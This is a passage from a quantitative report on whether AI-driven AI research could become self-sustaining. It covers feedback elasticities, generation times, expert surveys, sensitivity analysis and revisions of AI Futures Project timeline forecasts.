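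The middle elasticity is the least certain, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for AI progress to sustain itself. They get 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%. The estimated gain since early 2025 is 9% per point, which makes x about 0.56 and the long-run multiplier about 2.3 (own arithmetic). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback loop appears to be getting stronger.

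Their conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. They use a threefold yearly rise but also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all software. In the table, this rate varies while the growth of effort and the 6.5 stay the same. The 6.3-fold rate corresponds to the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use. All other figures are this report's calculations.

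| Yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency | r | Threshold per index point | x at 9% per point | x at 3% per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 6.3-fold | 1.68 | 9% | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

The conclusion reverses once yearly progress reaches about sevenfold. At tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The tenfold figure comes from the newsletter of Epoch AI, which warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by nearly an order of magnitude.

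The reversal is weaker than it looks, because the inputs are not independent. With an elasticity of 6.5, a tenfold yearly rise in algorithmic efficiency would add 15 index points a year, and fourfold growth in training computation would add 9, for a total of 24. But Claude Opus 4.8 scores only 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released more than a year earlier. A threefold rise in efficiency fits better, because it would add 7 points a year, for a total of 16. If efficiency does rise tenfold a year but adds only 7 points, the elasticity must be about 3.1, and the threshold returns to 15% (own arithmetic). Two models from one company are weak evidence, but a forecaster who changes one input should check whether the others still fit.

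The 9% is also probably too high, because it assumes the fourfold labour gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If the true gain was 2.7-fold, the upper end of the range METR's evidence supports, each point raised productivity by 6%, and x would be below 1 even with tenfold algorithmic progress. At 3% per point, the figure with a one-third weight on labour, algorithms would have to improve about 350-fold a year for x to reach 1 (own arithmetic).

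However, an average since early 2025 can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last 8 of the 16 points, productivity rose by 17% per point over those 8, above the original threshold. With the one-third weight on labour, the same gain is 6% per point, well below the threshold (own arithmetic).

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle elasticity, using spending. They multiply the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers by a measure of how well greater capability can substitute for extra copies. Existing estimates of that measure range from 0.15 to 0.3, so running AI researchers would have to take up at least half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and nothing else changes, a quarter might be enough (own arithmetic). Laboratories have not published this share,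 but rapid growth in agent use at OpenAI suggests that it is rising.

The evidence as a whole suggests that the loop is still below the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree but expect newer systems to be approaching it. They cite the same calibration, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The fixed-chip condition also leaves out growth in computing power that AI makes possible. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips. AI could also design better chips and, with robots, build more of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The hardware loops are slower because factories take years to build. Forecasts that assume fixed chips may therefore be accurate for the next two years but not for the decade.

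### The time each cycle takes

When x stays above 1, the equation makes A infinite on a particular date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models literally expects this, since AI will reach some limit first. He also shows that the asymptote depends on the unrealistic assumption that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next.

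In reality, AI systems help design a successor, a laboratory trains and tests it, and only then does the successor start work. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If each cycle takes three months, ten years contain 40 cycles. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after ten years, however large the additions become. The same is true if the cycles get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length, even a single day.

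An asymptote requires infinitely many cycles in a finite time, so the cycles must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so they never produce an asymptote. Ord gives the example of a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which the cycles shrink fast enough. AI researchers double the speed of computer chips in two years, then run on the faster chips and double it again in one year, then in six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. Eventually, factories would have to produce each new generation of chips within seconds.

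Growth can be faster than exponential even without an asymptote. Suppose each cycle adds the square of A to A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and exceeds three million after the fifth cycle (own arithmetic). Ord considers this kind of growth the normal result of a strong loop in models with realistic cycles.

Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through several phases. Growth would be steady and exponential while humans did the research. As AI took over, the cycles would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the cycles couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again at a much higher rate, until the technology neared its limits. If each cycle doubles A, shortening the cycle from six months to one month raises yearly growth from 4-fold to about 4,100-fold (own arithmetic).

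The minimum length of a cycle depends on what AI is improving. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself does not change. A new pretraining method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. According to Chan and colleagues, large training runs can now take three months or more. Laboratories can avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, though nobody knows how much this can improve it.

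A three-month cycle would not delay a strong feedback loop by much at first. With Chan and colleagues' values and instantaneous feedback, the pace of progress rises tenfold in 15 months if 4.5 months is the doubling time at the starting pace. (They get 17 months because they treat 4.5 months as the length of the whole first doubling, during which the pace is already rising.) If improvements speed up research only once every three months, the tenfold rise takes 18 months, or 24 with a six-month cycle (own arithmetic). Ord's argument therefore rules out infinite growth but is little reassurance about the first two years.

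Cycle length matters more when the loop is only slightly above the threshold. Burtsev shows that the effect of an improvement can't grow by more than a factor of x per cycle, however much research a laboratory does. With x at 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can grow by at most 44% a year (own arithmetic). Only a shorter cycle or a stronger loop can raise this limit.

Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But he warns that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels that nobody has reached yet. The limits on parallel research that Epoch AI described are another unknown.

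### Narrow acceleration and temporary spurts

A self-sustaining loop requires only that AI get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Ordinary growth in training might make AI better than people at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, for which there may be too little training data. Algorithmic efficiency could then improve faster while AI's usefulness in most jobs improved at the same pace as before.

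Progress would probably accelerate first on tasks with answers that are quick to check, such as programming, games and much of mathematics. AI systems can attempt such tasks many times and learn from the results without human help. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. A narrow acceleration could still spread if, for example, AI researchers discovered a way for models to learn from far less data. Until then, a forecaster who converts faster algorithmic progress into faster economic growth will overestimate the effect.

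The choice of measure can create a similar error. Ord's example is a system's average time between mistakes, which goes to infinity as accuracy approaches 100%, even though the system has only become reliable at a fixed set of tasks. METR's widely used measure, the length of tasks that AI can complete, could also become infinite even if AI were still worse than people at skills the tasks do not test.

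Acceleration can also stop soon after it starts. In the earlier example, two necessary processes each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one. A loop that started with a strength of 1.2 would fall below 1 once that process became 1.4 times as efficient, which would raise overall efficiency by only 17% (own arithmetic). Acceleration could resume if AI learned to improve the other process.

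Even if AI can improve everything, gains get harder as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way there, counted in doublings. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, progress stops accelerating after a roughly 70-fold gain in efficiency (own arithmetic) and then slows. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough can move the limit further away and restart the acceleration, so a slowdown would not show that AI had reached its final limit.

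## Comparing the result with what researchers and forecasters expect

Forecasters can check a calculated multiplier against the judgement of AI researchers and professional forecasters, but they first have to work out what their model implies for the exact question those people answered. AI researchers have said that halving past research effort would have reduced a decade's progress by 25% to 30%. Five researchers from leading companies thought that 900 times the research labour would make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. In two small panels, the median estimates of the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 were 20% and 8%. These answers roughly fit the models' short-run results, but they provide little information about λ, and several are plausible only if feedback is strong.

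### Half the research effort

AI Impacts, an AI research group, has asked machine-learning researchers three times how much progress depends on its inputs. It asked them to imagine a past decade in which "only half as much researcher effort had gone into AI research" (for example, with 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000), and then asked, "How much less progress in AI capabilities would you expect to have seen?" AI Impacts told respondents to write 50 if they thought progress was linear in the number of researchers, and gave 20 as another possible answer (*2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). Respondents could define progress as they liked.

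The 2016 sample came from authors at two leading conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 people replied, 21% of those contacted, and that 82% worked in academia. Only 71 answered the question about researcher effort, because each person saw a random selection of questions. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) repeated the survey with 738 respondents, 17% of those contacted. The table gives the median loss of progress for each change, with the number of answers in 2016 in brackets.

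| Imagined change over the past decade | 2016 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% (71) | 25% |
| Half the funding | 40% (68) | 35% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% (71) | 50% |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% (59) | 50% |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% (64) | 60% |

The largest survey, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows its results on these questions in a chart, without exact medians. Respondents again thought cheaper computing mattered most, and researcher effort and algorithms least. Opinions on every input varied widely. More people than expected answered 0% or 100%, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

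### What the answers imply about λ

If progress is proportional to R^λ, where R is research effort, halving the effort produces 0.5^λ times the progress. A 50% loss of progress implies a λ of 1. The median losses of 30% and 25% imply 0.51 and 0.42, close to the 0.39 measured for computer chess. With a λ of 0.42 to 0.51, ten times the effort would make progress 2.6 to 3.3 times as fast (own arithmetic).

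However, this translation ignores that improvements get harder to find. With half the effort, researchers would have used up the easy ones more slowly, so each year's work would have achieved more than the simple formula implies. The size of this correction depends on how fast effort was growing. The table uses the trend-years formula to calculate how much progress a field in balanced growth would have lost over a decade with half the effort (own arithmetic).

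| Yearly growth of effort | Loss if λ = 1 | Loss if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 29% |
| 4% | 45% | 27% |
| 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Tripling | 6% | 6% |

The 23% is Tadepalli's figure for growth in research and engineering staff across the AI sector. At that rate, the survey medians imply a λ of roughly 0.8 to 1.3 instead of 0.4 to 0.5 (own arithmetic). If effort had tripled every year, halving it would have delayed progress by only about eight months, whatever λ is, and the median answers would be far too high. A forecaster therefore can't determine λ from the survey without knowing what growth in effort the respondents had in mind.

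The question also covers only researchers, while R includes computing power. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in the worked example, the simple translation gives a λ of 1.2 to 1.5, which is too high to allow for duplicated work. The funding question matches R better because a budget pays for both staff and chips. Its medians imply a λ of 0.62 to 0.74 before any correction for difficulty. Comparing the two questions suggests that respondents gave labour a weight of about two-thirds (own arithmetic). That weight would be understandable in university groups, which have few chips.

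The examples in the questions may have influenced the answers. In 2016 the median for researcher effort fell between the two examples given, 20 and 50, and the hardware median of 50 fell between that question's examples, 20 and 75. The 2022 hardware median of 60% is hard to explain if progress is measured in doublings of efficiency, as it is in the models. A 5-fold fall in costs is 54% of a 20-fold fall on a logarithmic scale, so the smaller fall would have reduced progress by 46% even if cheaper hardware had produced all of it (own arithmetic). Many respondents were probably measuring progress differently.

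### Nine hundred times the labour

We can learn little about the enormous increases that AI could bring from a question about halving past inputs. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about such an increase, held in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered a scenario, also used by Davidson and Houlden, in which each employee has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. Computing power for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company has extra chips to run the copies.

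The researchers estimated how long a given amount of progress would take in this scenario. The table shows the speed-ups we calculated from their answers, along with their estimates for a single large project they had worked on.

| Researcher | 3 to 5 years of progress | 10 years of progress | 30 years or more | One project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | none | none | 2–10 |
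| 3 | none | none | 20 | 8–11, perhaps far more |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | none | 10 |
| 5 | 3 | 5–10 | none | none |

The median is 3.3, whether one takes each person's answer for the shortest period or for the longest. All five were very uncertain.

The worked example gives a similar initial result. With a one-third weight on labour and ρ at zero, 900 times the labour multiplies research effort by 9.7. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress becomes 5.3 times as fast with λ = 1 and 2.1 times as fast with λ = 0.5. Davidson and Houlden's 15-fold software speed-up for the same labour would make overall progress 8 times as fast, more than double the median (own arithmetic).

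The agreement does not hold over longer periods. In the model without feedback, a one-time rise in labour speeds up progress only temporarily. If effort had been tripling every year, three years of overall progress would take about two years, as Researcher 1 estimated. Ten years of progress would still take about nine (own arithmetic), but the three researchers who considered that period expected it to take between one and five years.

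They may have treated a temporary burst as permanent or assumed that the AI workforce would keep improving. One interviewee described such a feedback loop, in which a company trains each generation of models on the combined output of the previous one. Davidson estimates that progress with feedback would be 2.1 times the old pace. At that rate, ten years of progress would take slightly less than five years, which is close to Researcher 1's answer of four or five, but the higher answers require a stronger feedback loop.

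Most of the five said the main bottleneck was the time needed to run experiments. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not help enormously. Another pointed out that some methods work only in large models. For example, training on human feedback may improve GPT-3 or GPT-4 but not their smaller predecessors. Fields such as robotics also need data from the physical world, which arrives slowly however fast researchers think. Others said it would be difficult to divide work among so many researchers, who might spend much of their time reviewing one another's code.

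The researchers interviewed disagreed about how much more a company could get out of its existing chips. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 10% to fivefold for better-designed experiments, and from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible. The size of these gains largely determines how well labour can replace computing power, so the interviews don't settle the dispute over ρ. Researcher 3, the most optimistic, must expect a very weak bottleneck, because a 20-fold overall speed-up requires software to improve 39 times as fast. That is above the ceiling of 32 at ρ = −0.2 with equal weights and no duplication or feedback (own arithmetic).

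TasteVal's 2.3-fold gain in the use of computing time favours the higher estimates for experiment design. But each of its experiments ran on one chip, and one interviewee expected larger gains in small experiments than in large ones.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Forecasters can also estimate how likely a given acceleration is, which allows for the possibility that AI will not automate research soon. In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey that it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events in general.

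In the survey, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both raises it fourfold. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely.

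If software normally contributes half of the growth in effective compute and the other half continues at its old pace, six years of growth in two years would require ten years' worth of algorithmic progress at the trend rate. In the models, if effort had tripled every year and there were no feedback, research effort would have to jump to about 7,400 times its trend level with λ = 1, or 15,000 times with λ = 0.5. With a feedback loop at the self-sustaining threshold, it would have to jump to only 1.4 times its trend level with λ = 1, or 7.5 times with λ = 0.5 (own arithmetic). On these assumptions, the forecasters were mainly judging whether AI research would come close to sustaining itself within about three years. Their low probabilities are consistent with the evidence that the loop is still below the threshold.

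METR also asked how the forecasts would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The experts' view is similar to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about 60%, though that estimate only requires the faster pace to last one year, while METR's pilot required two.

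With so few participants, replacing one or two could have changed the medians considerably. The experts all had some experience of forecasting AI trends and only one had a doctorate in computer science, so they were not typical AI researchers. Written explanations suggested that some participants had understood the definitions differently. METR calls the results only suggestive.

In its surveys, AI Impacts asked a much larger group about feedback. One question concerned the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. In the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 29% of the 299 people who answered thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. Other respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would speed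 up dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimates were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. Most researchers are therefore uncertain about explosive growth, in line with the models' results, but these questions cover technology as a whole, which could speed up much later than AI research.

### Who answered, and when

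In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, including 11 current or former employees of frontier AI companies and 9 academics, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually takes over research. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth.

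The interviews did not produce a multiplier to compare with the models, and the sample was far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many because they had published on self-improving AI, and found ten of their participants through recommendations and professional contacts. But the divide between companies and universities helps in interpreting the other sources. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys are academics, and in 2023 people working in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Forethought interviewed only company researchers, found them through its authors' contacts, and believes they best represent people who expect fairly rapid progress. The surveys may therefore understate how fast company researchers expect progress to be, and Forethought's five interviews may overstate how fast the field expects it to be.

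Company researchers have seen more of the relevant work, but they also have reasons to believe in it. Nobody in either group has seen research labour rise 900-fold. Their expertise is in AI rather than forecasting, and small changes in wording can greatly alter their answers. Respondents to the 2023 survey implied that machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 17 years when asked to name the year, but within 34 years when asked for the probability by a given year. If wording alone can change answers twofold, a forecaster should not discard a calculated multiplier because a survey suggests half or double its value.

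All these answers also predate the AI systems of late 2026. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the forecast date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The METR panel would probably give different probabilities today, though not necessarily higher ones. Models have improved a great deal, but less time remains for the acceleration to happen, because a two-year period that ends before 2029 must begin by the end of 2026.

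New surveys may not solve this problem if the relevant evidence stays inside companies. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. If the models stayed internal, academics and professional forecasters would have to judge the effect of systems they had never used.

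## Testing how far a projection depends on its multipliers

Expert judgement is too imprecise to correct a calculated multiplier, but forecasters can still use sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs and recalculating, to find out which ones the result depends on. In the most detailed published example, one of the six inputs accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. In other projections, the form of the model affects the result more than any of the numbers in it.

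### The procedure

1. Name the conclusion under test: a date, a size, or a yes or no.
2. List the inputs, with a range and a source for each.
3. Vary one input at a time and keep the others at their central values.
4. Vary all the inputs together.
5. Rank the inputs by how much of the uncertainty each one causes.
6. Change the form of the model and repeat.

The ranking depends on the conclusion chosen in the first step. Without feedback, the returns to research, r, do not affect how many trend-years a tenfold rise in effort brings, but they strongly affect algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters who disagree about how much r matters may be using the same model to answer different questions.

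A small model shows how the second and third steps work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when AI will fully automate coding, meaning that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, and assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. With these inputs, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time (own arithmetic).

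| Input | Kokotajlo's median | Value tried | Date of full coding automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in August 2026 | 2 | 1.04 | April 2030 |
| | | 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 7 months | February 2029 |
| | | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift at full automation | 20 | 32 | September 2028 |
| | | 10 | December 2027 |

The 1.04 comes from a METR study and is roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound. The 4 and the 3.5 months come from Anthropic's staff surveys, and the 32 comes from the forecasters' full model. The 10 and the 7 months are round numbers chosen for comparison. Changing the present uplift moves the date by 31 months, about twice as much as changing the doubling time does, so measuring present uplift better would improve this forecast most.

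Changing one input at a time misses interactions between inputs. Lengthening the doubling time from five to seven months delays the date by 8 months if current uplift is 2, but by 18 months if it is 1.04, because more doublings remain in that case (own calculation). The fourth step is meant to catch these interactions.

### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

Tadepalli applies most of the procedure to the yes-or-no question of whether AI progress would become self-sustaining. His model separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of research that a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

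Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back everything else. If only capability improves, a laboratory spreads the same chips over more tasks, and its AI workforce does not grow. In the model, self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k·s·g_h / ((1 − σ)·g_R)

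Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Nobody can directly observe how fast the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking, so the other four inputs stand in for that rate. The length of task that AI can complete grows at the rate g_h, and s is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more training computation. The parameter k describes how research work divides between short and long tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.31, each doubling of the task length that AI can manage automates about 60% of the work that still needed people. The parameter σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another, and if it is zero, the slowest task determines the overall rate of progress.

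At the central values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold, though the first only barely does. The table shows how the lower of the two ratios changes when one input moves to either end of its range (own calculations). The last column gives Tadepalli's ranking.

| Input | Central value | Range | Lower ratio at each end of the range | Share of uncertainty |
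|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 0.49 and 2.35 | 45% |
| Staff growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 1.44 and 0.80 | 11% |
| Spread of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 1.07 and 1.07 | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 1.07 and 1.07 | 2% |
| Software share, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1.07 and 1.07 | 1% |
| Task-length growth, g_h | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 1.07 and 1.07 | 0% |

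None of the last four inputs alone can push the capability returns below 1, so they appear irrelevant on this test. But if k and σ are both at the bottom of their ranges, the capability returns fall to 0.53 and the answer changes to no (own arithmetic). Low values of both are quite possible. Tadepalli knows of no direct estimate of σ, and his central value for k depends on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. When he includes tasks of one hour or more, k falls to 0.52.

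### Random draws

Monte Carlo simulation varies all the inputs together. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, runs the model with those values and records the result. It repeats this many times to show how often each outcome occurs. The forecaster has to choose a range for each input and how likely each part of the range is. For example, Tadepalli makes every value of σ between 0 and 0.83 equally likely, but makes values of g_ν near 0.92 more likely than those at the edges of its range.

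He ran 200,000 draws. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. He considers this result firmer than the 49% because it doesn't depend on whether either ratio is just above or just below 1.

The simulation also gave a median of 2.01 for the capability returns, well below the 3.45 from the central values. The central values of k and σ are in the upper parts of their ranges, so most random draws give lower returns. A projection that reported only the central values would make the capability condition look more secure than the evidence supports.

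Whether a draw is explosive, meaning that both conditions hold, depends strongly on efficiency growth. In the slowest fifth of draws by efficiency growth, 0% were explosive, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The ranges of efficiency growth and staff growth largely explain both figures. In the slowest fifth, efficiency growth is below about 0.66 and staff growth is almost always higher, so the first condition nearly always fails. In the fastest fifth, efficiency growth is above 1.29, which is higher than any value of staff growth in the simulation, so the first condition always holds (own arithmetic). Whether those draws are explosive then depends only on the capability condition, which holds in 85% of all draws.

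### Ranking the inputs

A Sobol index measures how much of the uncertainty would disappear if someone learned the exact value of one input. For a yes-or-no answer, the usual measure of uncertainty is the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws that give a yes. The variance is largest when yes and no are equally common and zero when every draw gives the same answer.

Suppose an input is equally likely to be high or low, and the answer is yes in 90% of draws when it is high and 10% when it is low. Before anyone learns the input, p is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Afterwards, the variance is 0.09 in either case. Learning the input removes 64% of the variance, so its index is 0.64. If the two shares were 70% and 30%, the index would be 0.16 (own arithmetic). For an input that takes many values, the forecaster averages the remaining variance over all of them.

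Efficiency growth has an index of 0.45 in Tadepalli's simulation, meaning that learning it alone would remove 45% of the variance. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, and removing it requires learning both. Perfect knowledge of the other five would still leave 76% of the variance (own arithmetic), which is a strong reason to measure efficiency growth first.

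The ranking holds only for the ranges used for its inputs. Staff growth comes second with 11%, but its range covers only the leading laboratories. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown much more slowly, at a rate of about 0.2. If the range extended down to 0.2, staff growth would account for more of the uncertainty. A low index can therefore mean either that an input doesn't matter or that the forecaster gave it a narrow range.

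### Why 49% is not a probability

With 200,000 draws, the random error in the 49% is about a tenth of a percentage point (own arithmetic). More draws would make the simulation more precise but would add no information about AI. Tadepalli describes the figure as the share of draws from distributions he chose to span the published evidence, and he considers the data too noisy to support a precise probability.

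The share of draws in which the efficiency condition holds depends heavily on one low estimate of efficiency growth. His central value for that growth is a weighted average of four estimates: 1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09. The lowest, which excludes gains that depend on scale, gets a sixth of the weight. Without it, the average rises to 1.08, and the condition holds in about 70% of draws instead of 56%. The 0.09 is also far outside the simulation's range of 0.42 to 2.02, because he averaged the estimates before adding uncertainty around them. Picking one of the four at random for each draw would better reflect the disagreement between them, but the condition would still hold in about 57% of draws (own arithmetic), so the method of combining the estimates matters little for this result.

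The model also leaves out factors that no range of values can represent. It doesn't include computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. It also doesn't allow for AI with better research judgement than the best people, or for AI doing all research tasks, and either could make an explosion more likely. Nobody knows whether these omissions cancel out.

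The uncertainty also affects policy. Tadepalli calculates that, at his central estimate, regulators could rule out an explosion in the model by lowering the efficiency returns by about 6%. If the returns were 2.52, the top of his 95% interval, regulators would have to lower them by 60% (my calculation).

### A forecast that moved in both directions

The AI Futures Project has published several versions of its forecast, which show how the results changed with the assumptions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the model behind the group's scenario *AI 2027*. The new model projects when AI will automate coding, when it will then match the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste"), and how fast it will improve itself after that. The median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, largely because the new model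 assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The forecasters changed their views more because of these modeling changes than because of new evidence. They also acknowledged that only some inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

The dates then moved forward again, as this table of median forecasts for full coding automation shows.

| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
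|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo (2026) gives four reasons for the April change. The group adopted METR's revised measure of the length of tasks AI can complete and added data on new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the measure's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought full coding automation would require, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. On a steady four-month doubling trend, that last change alone brings the date forward by about six months (own arithmetic), roughly a third of the total shift, so a judgement about the required task length can affect the projection as much as data on the speed of progress.

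In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the capability needed for full coding automation, one from coding uplift and one from AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share the rest of the model and he chose the inputs for each. The group warns that its members may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

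A much larger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. If METR is right, either the ranges were too narrow or the model had the wrong form. Lifland and his co-authors looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

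The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these, the median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers was February 2027. The date was later when they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect such a system in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with a 50% chance that the system would arrive before 2029.

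In 2025, the same assumption about how much AI speeds up research had moved the forecast date later, and in 2026 it had moved the date earlier. The February date also depends on the small and unusual group of simulations that passed the filter, and on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI had caused.

METR's central estimate, that progress is 1.7 times as fast, can also be used to test how the worked example converts labour into progress. If training computation used to account for half of progress and still contributes at its old pace, software must be improving 2.4 times as fast as before. With λ at 1 and a one-third weight on labour, that requires a labour multiplier of 14, far above the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring. With a two-thirds weight, a multiplier of 3.7 would be enough. At the bottom of METR's range, where progress is 1.3 times as fast,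 the one-third weight requires a multiplier of only about 4, even if AI caused all of the acceleration (own arithmetic). So either METR's central estimate is too high, labour has become far more productive since spring, or the worked example gives labour too little weight. Better data on that weight would do more to show which explanation is right than another survey of λ.

### When computing power grows more slowly

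*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests how a projected date shifts when one input, the growth of computing power, changes. It projects growth in task length by multiplying future growth in computing power by the past ratio of task-length growth to computing-power growth. The forecast doesn't need separate values for λ and β because the past ratio already includes their effect. Changing r changes the forecast only if the forecaster doesn't refit the rest of the model to past data.

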